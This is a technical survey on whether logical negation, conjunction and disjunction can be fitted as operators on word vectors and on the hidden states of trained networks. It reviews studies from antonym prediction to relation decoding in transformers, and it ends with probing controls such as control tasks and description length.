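Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, argue that a matrix for "not" should not copy classical logic. "Good" is more positive than "not bad", although "good" and "bad" are opposites. "Not not bad" has no strong polarity either way. Negation also preserves the topic, because something that is not blue usually still has a colour.

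They therefore split a word's representation into three parts. The *domain* is what kind of property the word describes, such as colour. The *value* is which colour it is. The *function* is how the word acts on other words. Negation leaves the domain and the function alone, but reverses and shrinks at least part of the value:

(d, v) → (d, −μv), with 0 < μ < 1

If μ is 0.8, a value of 1 becomes −0.8 after one negation and 0.64 after two, which violates the law of double negation by design.

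The proposal that English negation is weaker than logical negation makes fitted operators harder to interpret. A fitted eigenvalue of −0.9 could be correct, or noise could have pulled it there from −1 (original derivation). An analyst can't tell which from the eigenvalue alone, and would need observed vectors for doubly negated phrases or a way to vary the noise.

Hermann and colleagues also show that one existing type of network cannot implement their scheme. In the matrix-vector model of Socher and colleagues, every word has both a vector v and a matrix M. Without the model's nonlinear step, combining words a and b gives

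v = M_a v_b + M_b v_a
M = M_a + M_b

"Not" should reverse the value of any word it combines with, so M_not must be the matrix that flips and shrinks values. But "not blue" should also act on other words as "blue" does, so M_not + M_blue must equal M_blue, which contradicts the first requirement because it makes M_not zero. The proposed solution gives each word a weight that controls how much of its matrix passes into the larger phrase, and sets this weight to zero for "not". The word then changes "blue" without affecting how the phrase combines with "car".

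They assert that a simple nonlinear step would not fix the problem, but they report no experiments. The scheme also requires separate domain and value components, and ordinary word vectors do not indicate which numbers belong to which.

### Learning to predict opposites

Rimell, Mabona and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Negate Adjectives with Bilinear Models*, found a way to approximate the domain. For "cold", they averaged the vectors of related words, leaving out "cold" itself. The related words came mainly from WordNet, a hand-built database of word relations. Their network takes the word's vector x and this average z, and computes

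h = σ((W_e z) x)
y = (W_d h) z

W_e and W_d are three-dimensional tables of weights, σ is a nonlinear function, and y is the predicted vector. z determines the map applied to x, so the network can negate temperature words differently from emotion words.

Rimell and colleagues treated negating an adjective as predicting its antonym. They trained their models on about 20,000 antonym pairs from WordNet and used two main tests. The first consisted of 367 multiple-choice questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. In one question, the correct antonym of "piquant" is "bland", one of five options. The second test checked whether the word closest to the predicted vector was an acceptable antonym.

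They also repeated the training after removing all words in the same WordNet category as a test word. For example, if "cold" was in the test, the model was not trained on "hot", "cool" or "tepid". The table gives the results on the GRE words.

| Model | Questions right | Same, related words removed | Closest word is an antonym | Same, related words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map: choose the most similar word | 0.50 | – | 0.05 | – |
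| Linear map of the word | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Linear map of the word and its domain | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Bilinear network | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Guessing would get 20% of the questions right. Choosing the most similar word gets 50% right, because antonyms occur in similar contexts and often have similar vectors.

Removing related words from training brings the test closer to the second level of generalization, new topics. In the standard condition, a model tested on "hot" could have been trained on the pair "burning" and "cold", so it only had to treat "hot" like "burning". With related words removed, the linear map that used only the word scored only slightly above the no-map baseline on the questions. Rimell and colleagues conclude that models without domain information had been memorizing the antonyms of similar words.

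A simple calculation suggests why the models with domain information did better. Suppose a word's vector x is the sum of a domain part and a value part, and z, the centre of the word's neighbours, is roughly the domain part. Then 2z − x, the reflection of x through z, keeps the domain and reverses the value (original derivation). A linear map that receives both x and z can express this reflection. The bilinear network got only about 11 more questions right than that linear map, but it was much better at producing a vector right next to an antonym.

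Many adjectives, such as "quarterly", have no antonym, so a map to antonyms has no correct output for them. A logical "not" must accept any operand, and English speakers have no difficulty with "not quarterly". On a second set of 99 adjectives, which included "quarterly", "biblical" and "taxonomic", the bilinear network's closest word was an antonym only 39% of the time.

### Antonyms and complements

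Even when an antonym exists, it may have different truth conditions from the negation. Consider three bowls of soup:

| Soup | "hot" | "not hot" | "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steaming | true | false | false |
| Lukewarm | false | true | false |
| Chilled | false | true | true |

"Cold" implies "not hot", but something that is not hot may be lukewarm. The logical *complement* of "hot" covers everything that is not hot, including lukewarm things. Linguists call pairs with a middle ground, such as "hot" and "cold", *contrary*, and pairs without one, such as "present" and "absent", *contradictory*. A map from words to their antonyms can satisfy the matching condition for contradictory pairs but not for contrary ones.

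Testing an operator against logical laws does not always reveal this mistake. A perfect antonym map obeys double negation, since the opposite of the opposite of "hot" is "hot", but it fails De Morgan's law. "Not (hot or cold)" describes lukewarm soup and is equivalent to "not hot and not cold". Replacing each negated adjective with its antonym gives "cold and hot", which soup cannot be at once (original derivation).

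An obvious alternative is to do what Baroni and Zamparelli did for adjectives and use the observed vector for "not hot" as the target. One might expect this vector to be near "cold", in which case the operator would learn the antonym anyway. Aina, Bernardi and Fernández (2018), in *A distributional study of negated adjectives and antonyms*, found the opposite. They treated each negated adjective as a single word, trained word vectors on a corpus of 2.7 billion words and computed

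Shift = sim(not a, antonym of a) − sim(not a, a)

where sim is cosine similarity. A positive shift means that the negated adjective is closer to the antonym than to the original adjective. The average was −0.19 for antonyms with different roots, such as "hot" and "cold", and −0.04 for pairs such as "happy" and "unhappy". "Not cold" was therefore closer to "cold" than to "hot".

The same was true of contradictory pairs, where negating one adjective logically implies the other. Their average shift was −0.19, close to the −0.18 for contrary pairs, although only 28 contradictory cases qualified. The closest adjective to "not dead" was "dead", followed by "half-dead" and then "alive". Double negation did not cancel either, since "not unhappy" was closer to "unhappy" than to "happy".

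Aina and colleagues point out that people may choose a negated adjective to contradict an expectation or to be polite, so the negated phrase appears in different contexts from the antonym. For instance, someone might say "not dead" after a rumour of a death, in a conversation that is mostly about dying. The phrase's vector reflects these contexts rather than the situations in which the phrase is true.

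The choice of training target determines which mistake a negation operator learns. An operator trained on antonyms moves "hot" all the way to "cold" and skips the middle. One trained on observed phrases such as "not hot" can fit well by returning a vector close to "hot". Aina (2017) learned a linear map of this second kind in a master's thesis, *Not logical*. Any such map needs to outperform a baseline that returns the adjective's vector unchanged. Even a perfect fit would show only that the map predicts how people use negated phrases.

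### Operators aimed at truth

Lewis (2020), in *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, tried to target truth more directly by building the complement into the representation. She represents a word by a matrix W that combines the vectors of its kinds, such as "dog", "cat" and "whale" for "mammal". "Not w" is then I − W, the same form of negation that Moreira and colleagues use. Under this negation, if dogs are a kind of mammal, then non-mammals are a kind of non-dog, as logic requires.

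She tested this on pairs of short sentences, for example whether "some non-mammals run" implies "some non-dogs move". With the better of her two measures, comparing only the nouns gave an AUROC of 0.93 for ordinary sentences and 0.92 when the nouns were negated. This looks like successful generalization to negation, but the measure guarantees it. The score depends only on the difference between two matrices, and

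(I − A) − (I − B) = B − A

so negating both nouns and swapping their order leaves the score unchanged (original derivation). The small gap between the two figures comes from random resampling. When she combined the nouns with their verbs, which is a more informative test, her three composition methods scored 0.87–0.90 on sentences with negated nouns. That was worse than ignoring the verb.

In another master's thesis, *A gentle introduction to Quantum Natural Language Processing*, Le Du (2021) fitted connectives to truth values instead of choosing them. A sentence's grammar determines the layout of a small quantum circuit, and its words contribute adjustable settings. The circuit outputs a single quantum bit, which counts as "true" or "false" depending on which of two states it is closer to. "Not", "and" and "or" each added one setting.

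The circuits gave the right truth value for 70% of sentences with "not" alone and 62% with all three connectives. These figures combine training and test sentences, so neither is a pure measure of generalization. The first experiment used 20 sentences, half for training and half for testing, and the circuits scored 50% on the training half and 90% on the test half. The second used 100 sentences, 90 for training and 10 for testing, and the circuits scored 59% and 70%. Because the experiments differed in size and split, the lower overall score with three connectives doesn't necessarily mean that the connectives interfere with one another.

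Le Du also searched for settings at random and reported the best ones. If true and false are equally likely, guessing gets at least 14 out of 20 sentences (70%) right about 6% of the time, so a search through many settings could easily reach that score by luck (original derivation). In an earlier experiment without connectives, adding one ordinary verb, "is happy", had reduced the score from 79% to 62%. The circuits may have had too few settings for a larger vocabulary, whether or not the new words were logical.

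### Negation as a choice among alternatives

A defender of distributional models could reply that the logical complement is the wrong target for ordinary language. A listener who hears "This is not a dog" is more likely to think of a wolf than of a screwdriver, though neither is a dog. Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017) argue in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives* that negation in conversation usually suggests such an alternative, and that word vectors are well suited to predicting which one.

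The researchers paired 50 nouns with possible alternatives and put each pair into two types of sentence. The first type corrects a mistaken label, as in "This is not a dog, it is a wolf". The second reports that one thing is missing but another is present, as in "There is no dog here, but there is a wolf". At least ten people rated the plausibility of each sentence from 1 to 5. About 1,200 pairs remained for each type after the researchers discarded those on which the raters disagreed. On the held-out pairs, the similarity between the two noun vectors correlated with the average rating at 0.86 for the first type and 0.89 for the second. The researchers' own ratings correlated with it only slightly more strongly, at 0.89 and 0.93.

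This is strong evidence that similarity predicts alternatives, but not for a fitted "not", because the calculation does not use one. Kruszewski and colleagues also fitted matrices for whole frames such as "this is" and "this is not", using the same kind of regression as Baroni and Zamparelli. The correlations fell to 0.70 and 0.78 when they compared the resulting phrase vectors. Further training on human ratings raised them to 0.87 and 0.90, but the same training on plain nouns did almost as well. In a small test of nested use, they also applied a separate "not" matrix to the output of the "this is" matrix, but dropped this version because it performed poorly on their development data. The test gave no sign of a reusable operator.

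The reply justifies some of what the fitted maps do, since an operator that turns "hot" into "cold" may correctly predict what a speaker wants to suggest. But the suggestion also depends on context, which a fixed map cannot capture. Kruszewski and colleagues note that pills could be an alternative to dogs in a discussion of treatments for depression. They therefore propose that negation should produce probabilities for what might come next instead of a single vector.

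Similarity also fails to exclude the original word, which negation must do. Every word is most similar to itself, so similarity alone would rank "dog" as the best alternative to "dog". This flaw did not lower its score in the experiment, because the researchers removed sentences like "This is not a cat, it is a cat" after raters answered them too inconsistently. They acknowledge that their data also contained too few synonyms, such as "automobile" and "car", which would cause the same problem. As a possible solution, they suggest a scoring rule that gives very low probabilities to words too similar to the negated one.

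Such a rule would exclude dogs, but it would still treat unlikely alternatives as nearly ruled out. Someone who points at a screwdriver and says "This is not a dog" is saying something odd but true. An operator that turned "not a dog" into "a wolf" would make the sentence false.

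## Operators fitted to the hidden states of trained networks

A trained network uses its hidden states to produce answers, so an analyst can apply a fitted "not" to a state, let the rest of the network process the result, and check whether the answers are the ones that logic requires. Word vectors from a word-count model can't be used to test whether an operator turned a true sentence into a false one, because nothing in the model uses the vectors to produce an answer. Andreas and Klein built their study around checking the network's answers in this way.

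### The reference game

The study uses a game that FitzGerald and colleagues introduced in 2013. A speaker sees a scene, or *world*, of up to 20 objects with attributes such as colour and shape, with the targets marked. A listener sees the same objects without the marks and has to find the targets from the speaker's message. Human speakers produced 4,170 descriptions, such as "all green objects that are not a triangle", for 273 rounds of the game. Each description comes with a translation into logical notation.

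Andreas and Klein replaced both players with halves of a neural network. The encoder compresses the objects and the marks into a message of 64 numbers. The decoder takes this message and the features of one object at a time, and accepts or rejects that object. They trained both halves together on randomly generated scenes until the decoder was almost always right. The network received no human descriptions, so any "not" in its messages had to come from playing the game.

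A table of the objects that the decoder accepted across many worlds represents a message's meaning. A program can build the same kind of table for a human description by evaluating its logical translation in those worlds, so a message, which is a list of 64 numbers, can be compared directly with an English phrase. The tables for the network's messages matched those for the most common human description of the same scene on 92% of objects. They matched on every object in 63% of worlds, and the full tables matched for 35% of messages.

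### Fitting and testing "not", "and" and "or"

Andreas and Klein then looked for messages that stood in a known logical relation. For negation, they collected pairs of messages from the training set in which the table of one message, f, matched that of a human description, such as "green", and the table of the other, f′, matched that of the description's negation, "not green". They used these pairs to estimate the matrix N by least squares.

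For conjunction they needed three messages, where the third, f″, behaved like the "and" of the first two. They chose the matrix M that minimizes the sum of ‖Mf + Mf′ − f″‖², and fitted a separate M for "or" in the same way. (Exact idempotence would force these two matrices to be identical, as shown earlier.)

To test the operator, they applied it to messages from the test set that matched a known description and decoded the output in many worlds. They then compared the resulting table with three predictions. The *logical* prediction comes from the negated or combined description. The *literal* prediction accepts only objects identical to one of the original targets, as if the message were a list of things to look for. The *random* prediction accepts or rejects each object with equal probability, and scored 0.50 on objects and 0 on worlds and tables for all three operators.

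| Operator | Prediction | Objects | Worlds | Full tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Literal | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Negation | Logical | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Disjunction | Literal | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Disjunction | Logical | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Conjunction | Literal | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Conjunction | Logical | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The logical prediction scores higher than the literal one in every case, but the object column overstates how well the operators work, especially "and". Few objects are both green and triangular, so a rule that rejects nearly everything will usually be right about a conjunction. The literal prediction already reaches 0.81 for "and", and the logical prediction only cuts the disagreement roughly in half, from 19% to 10% of objects. For negation, it cuts the disagreement from 50% to 3%.

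Pooling all objects also hides the difficult cases. "And" and "or" give different answers only for objects that one operand accepts and the other rejects. Suppose each operand accepts a third of the objects, independently of the other. The operands then agree on five ninths of the objects, and an operator that handled those correctly but guessed on the rest would still score 78% (original derivation). Separate scores for each row of the truth table would show whether the fitted operators do better than guessing when the operands disagree.

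The object column also doesn't rank the operators reliably. "Or" scores slightly higher than "and" on objects, at 0.92 against 0.90, but "and" is correct on the full table almost twice as often. The errors of "and" must be concentrated in fewer messages, while "or" has at least one error in most of them.

The negation test used only messages that already matched a human description, so every input had exactly the right meaning. N introduced at least one error in 55% of cases, leaving a score of 0.45 on full tables. This score is not directly comparable to the 35% rate at which ordinary messages match human descriptions, because those messages were not selected for being correct.

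### What the design establishes

The main strength of this design is that it tests N's outputs with a decoder that was trained before N was fitted and did not change afterwards. A new classifier trained on those outputs could have learned to compensate for their faults. The target vectors also came from the network itself, and the test used new examples. Together, these features make it hard to attribute the 97% merely to a flexible map.

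The result may still depend on how simple the game is. In a two-dimensional plot of the messages, negation looks roughly like a reflection through a central point. A simple decoder could produce this pattern. Suppose it computes a weighted sum of the message's numbers, with weights that depend on the object, and accepts the object if the sum is positive. Multiplying a message f by −1 then reverses every decision in every world, so −f is a perfect negation of f and no operator needs to be fitted (original derivation). Negation can reverse the whole message because a message in this game only divides objects into accepted and rejected ones. A sentence also has a subject matter, which "not" must leave unchanged. Andreas and Klein do not report how well −f performs. Comparing it with the fitted matrix would show how much the matrix adds.

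Their choice of pairs is another limitation, because they selected messages that already behaved like a description and its negation. The result is still not circular, since two messages could have opposite tables without any linear map connecting such pairs in general. Andreas and Klein point out that a network could in principle place every rule at an unrelated point in the space. But the selection restricts the result to messages with tidy, human-like meanings, and judging by the 35% figure, most messages probably don't have such meanings.

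Andreas and Klein don't report the number of pairs, so readers can't compare it with the 4,096 weights in each matrix. They also didn't run a control with shuffled pairs, which would show how well the same procedure does when there is no relation to find. They held out examples but not attributes, so N may have been fitted to "green" and "not green" in one set of scenes and then tested on "green" in another.

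They also did not test repeated application. For negation, they could have done so without new data, by applying N twice and checking whether the decoder returned the original table.

### Linear maps from subjects to facts

A language model has no listener that accepts or rejects objects, but its later layers do predict the next token. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used this prediction to test maps for facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Here the subject is Miles Davis, the relation is "plays the instrument" and the object is the trumpet. For each relation, they looked for a single map from the subject's hidden state s, at a middle layer, to the final-layer state o from which the model predicts the object:

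o ≈ βWs + b

They estimated W by averaging the *Jacobian* over eight examples instead of fitting W by least squares. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. The vector b is the average remainder. The scaling factor β, which is the same for every relation, compensates for the averaged matrix underestimating how strongly o responds to s.

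This method extracts the map from the model's own computation, so it needs very few examples. An ordinary regression on the same eight examples did worse, as expected in a space with thousands of dimensions. Applying a constant shift or leaving the subject's state unchanged also did worse.

Their main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model already predicted correctly. They counted a map as faithful when it produced the same first token as the full model. Average faithfulness was 59%. Setting β to zero gives a map that ignores the subject and always returns b. This map still matched the model 17% of the time because some answers are very common.

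Results varied widely between relations. The maps worked for most subjects in 48% of the relations, but no linear method got above 6% for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J could name 69 of them. The information is clearly in the model, so the maps must have failed because of their linear form. If a linear map for "not" failed, that would be equally weak evidence that a model cannot negate.

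Hernandez and colleagues also used an approximate inverse of W to change the model's answers. To make it answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they calculated how the model's hidden state for Miles Davis would have to change, then made that change while the model was running. Such edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, which suggests that the maps capture something the model uses, and not only a correlation between two sets of vectors.

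Later work varied the form of the map. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, removed the constant b and kept only the matrix. Faithfulness fell from 95% to 90% on 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, and from 61% to 40% on other relations. Constant shifts failed on word forms but did better elsewhere. In tests on several languages with another model, the matrix alone scored 19% on the typical colours of things, a shift alone 45%, and the two together 70%. So no single form suits every relation, and a study that tries only one may underestimate how regular the states are. Because of a data-processing problem, Xia and Kalita did not test gradable antonyms such as "hot" and "cold", which would have been relevant to negation.

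*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained its maps on 80% of the subjects for each relation and tested them on the rest. It scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer ranked first, ½ for one ranked second, and so on. At the best layer, the average ranged from 0.44 for facts about films to 0.69 for facts about people, well above the score from always giving the most common answer. The linear structure therefore extends to subjects outside the training set.

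However, none of these maps can be nested. They take a middle-layer state and return a final-layer state or a vector for the answer token, neither of which is a suitable input for the same map. An analyst who built a "not" this way could test it on new statements but could not apply it twice to check double negation (original derivation).

### Maps that work for the wrong relation

A map that works on new subjects may still represent something broader than the relation it is named after. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying every map to the subjects of every other relation. They used the original 47 relations and an extended set of 79 chosen to overlap in meaning.

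Many maps were interchangeable. Three maps that predict the gender a model associates with an occupation, a degree subject or a character trait each scored about 65% on all three tasks. The occupation map did better on character traits than the character-trait map did. The maps for the colour of a fruit's inside and outside could also replace each other, although neither scored much above 30%. Christ and colleagues conclude that these maps extract a general property, such as gender or country, rather than a specific relation. In some cases the overlap was only in spelling. For example, a map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "smallest" and "small" can begin with the same token.

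The map for adjective antonyms also worked on nouns, and vice versa. This is some evidence for a general "opposite" map, but antonyms are not logical complements, as the soup example showed.

The same swap would be a useful test of fitted connectives. Andreas and Klein could have scored their "or" matrix on the conjunction task and their "and" matrix on the disjunction task. "And" and "or" give the same result whenever their operands have the same truth value, so a map that only blended its inputs might do fairly well on both tasks, much like the map for the colour of fruit (original derivation).

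Christ and colleagues then trained a compact model to generate a relation's map from a vector representing the relation, which let them test it on relations left out of training. On the extended set, the model succeeded only when a training relation was so similar that its map would have worked anyway. On arithmetic operations, such as adding or subtracting a fixed number, the generated maps were right 96% of the time on average.

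The arithmetic result shows that learned operations can generalize to new operators when the operators form a regular family. But logic has only four truth functions with one input and 16 with two, so an analyst could not fit hundreds of these connectives and interpolate between them (original derivation).

### The average effect of "not"

Researchers have also estimated "not" directly, usually as a constant shift. Yoon and colleagues took pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and subtracted one hidden state from the other at the last token of the prompt. They used only cases where the model correctly changed its answer. In Gemma 3-12B, at layer 22, the differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to their mean, which indicates a strong common direction.

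Subtracting the mean difference from the state of a negated question restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, which is a large effect for a single fixed vector. It may have failed in the other cases partly because a fixed vector cannot reproduce the part of each difference that varies from question to question, which might carry information about the answer. If every difference had a cosine of 0.853 to the mean, this varying part would make up about 27% of the difference's squared length, and the other 73% would lie along the common direction (original derivation).

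*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measures the same kind of difference in models that represent images and text in one vector space. Adding "not" moved a text vector by 31% of its length, and the shifts for different concepts had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.62. The figure for Gemma is much higher, but the two are not directly comparable because Gemma's measures similarity to the mean shift. For many vectors of equal length, an average pairwise similarity of 0.62 corresponds to a similarity of about √0.62 ≈ 0.79 to their mean (original derivation).

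The shift pointed the right way but was not very useful. When the researchers used it to rank images, those without the named concept scored higher than those with it 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. A direction can therefore be consistent across concepts and still only partly work as negation.

A constant shift can't express logical negation, so the vectors in these studies are more plausibly markers that later layers use to change the answer. *How Language Models Process Negation*, discussed in a later section, similarly concludes from circuit studies that a "not" direction exists but that simple addition cannot explain how models handle negation.

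### Adding two search criteria

The clearest result on "or" in a large language model comes from an operator that was not fitted. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B short lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked it to find the fruit. They traced the selection to 79 *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in the text. Each head computes a *query* vector at the current position and a *key* vector for each earlier token. The head takes more information from tokens whose keys have a larger product with the query.

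In these heads, the query works as a search criterion that transfers between prompts. The researchers copied the queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit in one list into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in another. The model then chose the fruit from the second list in 86.3% of 512 trials. Copying the queries of randomly chosen heads never had this effect. Copying the original heads' queries still worked in 80% of trials when the first list contained no fruit, so the queries must encode the criterion and not a particular answer.

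Next, they added the queries for two criteria, such as "fruit" and "vehicle", and inserted the sum into a prompt that asked for something else. Each list contained exactly one item that satisfied either criterion, and the model chose it in 334 of 512 trials (65.2%). If only one criterion had taken effect in each trial, and the correct item had matched each criterion equally often, the success rate would have been about 43%, half of the 86.3% for a single criterion (original derivation). So both criteria probably remained active in many trials, although the combination was clearly less reliable than a single criterion.

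A simple property of attention can explain this. Multiplying a key by the sum of two queries gives the sum of the two separate products, so an item scores well if it satisfies either criterion. But the same sum could also implement "and". Suppose an item gets one point for each criterion it meets, and the criteria are "red" and "fruit":

| Item | Points | "red or fruit" | "red and fruit" |
|---|---|---|---|
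| Cherry | 2 | true | true |
| Banana | 1 | true | false |
| Fire engine | 1 | true | false |
| Pen | 0 | false | false |

If the model picks the item with the most points from this list, it picks the cherry, as "red and fruit" requires. If the cherry and the fire engine are removed, it picks the banana, as "red or fruit" requires (original derivation). The experiment could not distinguish these readings because only one item in each list met either criterion. A stricter test would use lists with several qualifying items and ask the model to count or name all of them.

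The operator also depends on the order of the prompt. When the question came before the list, copying a single criterion almost never worked. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that, in this order, the model checks each item as it reads the list and stores the result with the item, so it relies less on a search criterion at the end. A vector that acts as a logical part in one order may therefore have little effect in the other, even though the model answers correctly in both. The researchers show a few examples in which the same heads attend to the right items for a negated criterion, but they did not test negation systematically or try to build it by subtracting queries.

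### Operators that hold by design

*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) imposes logical operators from outside the network instead of searching for them within it. The system detects concepts in a language model's activations, such as "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA", then applies logical rules written by the user, for example that these three together indicate the Golden Gate Bridge. The connectives obey the laws of logic because an ordinary program executes them. Success therefore shows that the system can detect the basic concepts, but does not show whether the model combines them in the same way.

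*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) applies Boolean operations to the activations more directly. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the directions in which a concept's activations vary most and weakens the others. Its negation is the identity matrix minus the conceptor. Negating "sentiment" preserved at least 80% of the structure for political leaning and depression, because the concepts overlapped little. However, when concepts were distant, this lack of overlap also left "and" with almost no shared directions to keep.

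This "not" also differs in meaning from the one in a sentence, because it removes information about sentiment, whereas negating "the film is good" should keep that information and change the claim.

Moreira and colleagues, whose subspace representations appeared earlier, trained the network itself to suit the operators. They trained it on about 550,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. To test the model, they wrote 600 combinations of simple statements about 150 scenes. One scene was "Two children are sitting on a red picnic blanket, eating sandwiches". The combination "people are eating and people are sitting directly on the grass" contradicts it. The table shows the range of AUROC values across versions of each model.

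| Representation | A and B | A and not B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors | 0.83–0.91 | 0.49–0.69 |
| Boxes | 0.90–0.92 | not available |
| Subspaces | 0.95–0.97 | 0.90–0.96 |

Box models represent a sentence as a rectangular region. Two boxes can intersect, but the region outside a box is not a box, so these models have no operator for "not".

The gap on negation is large, but Moreira and colleagues used a weak operator on the ordinary vectors. They averaged two vectors for "and", subtracted one from the other for "and not", and passed the result to a classifier trained only on ordinary sentences. A "not" fitted by least squares would have been a stronger baseline.

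The subspace model also had more training in negation than it may seem. The model measures entailment by how much of the first sentence's subspace lies inside the second's. If P and Q are the matrices for the two sentences, the score is Tr(PQ)/Tr(P), where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Replacing Q with its negation, I − Q, gives

Tr(P(I − Q))/Tr(P) = 1 − Tr(PQ)/Tr(P)

A score of 0.1 for "people are sitting on the grass" therefore guarantees a score of 0.9 for its negation. Every training pair labeled "contradiction" pushed the first score down and so the second one up (original derivation). The model never trained on combinations with "not", but it had thousands of examples of what its "not" should do. This identity does not guarantee the whole result, because the test combinations also involve "and".

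Even built-in operators are only approximate here, because the model uses soft projectors. Moreira and colleagues derive upper limits on the errors. If the matrix for each operand is off by at most 0.1, the error is at most 0.1 for negation, 0.2 for "and" and 0.4 for "or". The test combined at most one "and" with one "not", so it does not show how quickly errors grow in longer formulas.

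## Control tasks and baselines for fitted maps

Moreira and colleagues chose their "not" in advance, so it had no weights that could memorize examples. A "not" fitted by least squares may have millions of weights, and its score means little unless we know how well the same procedure does when there is no negation to find. Researchers who train probes ran into this problem first, and their controls can be used for operators with some changes.

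### Random labels for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate part-of-speech probe reads the answer from the hidden states or learns the task during its own training. Their states came from ELMo, a recurrent language model. They built a *control task* in three steps:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus, such as "dog" or "ran".
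2. Give each word a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech tags, choosing common tags more often so that the overall frequencies stay similar.
3. Apply that label to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence, and train the same kind of probe on these labels.

If "dog" happens to get the label "verb" in the control task, it keeps that label everywhere it appears. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. It can only guess the labels of words that weren't in the training data. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

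| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which lets the probe compute nonlinear functions, raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. One likely reason is the larger probe's size, since ELMo's states have 1,024 numbers, which gives the linear probe about 46,000 weights and the larger one more than a million (original derivation). Low selectivity makes high accuracy weaker evidence about the hidden states, because the probe could have done well without any grammatical structure in them, but it does not prove that the probe memorized the real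 labels.

Several *regularizers*, methods that limit a probe's complexity, increased selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did so with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also helped, as did weight decay, which penalizes large weights, but only at some settings. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, randomly sets some of the probe's inputs and intermediate values to zero during training. It made the linear probe more selective, but not the larger one.

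Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe may rely on it more there.

### Information and ease of extraction

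Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. Let T be the label and R the hidden state. The information that the state carries about the label is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after observing the state. On average, no probe can predict the label better than H(T | R) allows, so every probe gives a lower limit on the information, and the best probe gives the closest one. Processing a state can't add information about the label, so a probe can only extract what is already there. On this view, analysts should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is.

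Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by this argument, a perfect probe would teach us only about language, not about the network. If every sentence has its own distinct states, those states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

They propose a *control function*, which removes context by replacing each state with a fixed vector for the word. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. Fixed word vectors left 0.39 bits and the states of BERT, an early transformer, left 0.23, so context removed a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. The estimated gain from context was negative in six of the 11 languages they tested. The true gain can't be negative, so these estimates reflect imperfect probes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) derives the error of this estimate, which is small when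 the probe fits the real states and the control vectors about equally well.

Pimentel and colleagues also object that a lookup table is the ideal way to solve a control task. Maximizing selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

The argument is sound if the question is how much information the states contain. But Hewitt and Liang's results are more useful as evidence about how easily a probe can extract that information, and Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that ease of extraction is a meaningful question they did not formalize. For fitted operators, it is the only question left, because a lookup table can always fit perfectly. It depends on how simple the map is and how few examples an analyst needs to find it.

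Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how accurately a probe predicts labels together with how easily it learns to do so. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and both train the same probe on them. She uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of labels, then both retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process. The total number of bits sent is the *description length*. If the labels follow a regular pattern, a probe can learn it from few examples, so later labels soon take few bits to send, whereas random labels continue to take many.

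On ELMo's word-vector layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 96.3% on the control task, which uses random labels, and 93.7% on the real task. Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that the layer encodes random labels better than grammar. Description length gave the sensible order, with 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings, while description length never did.

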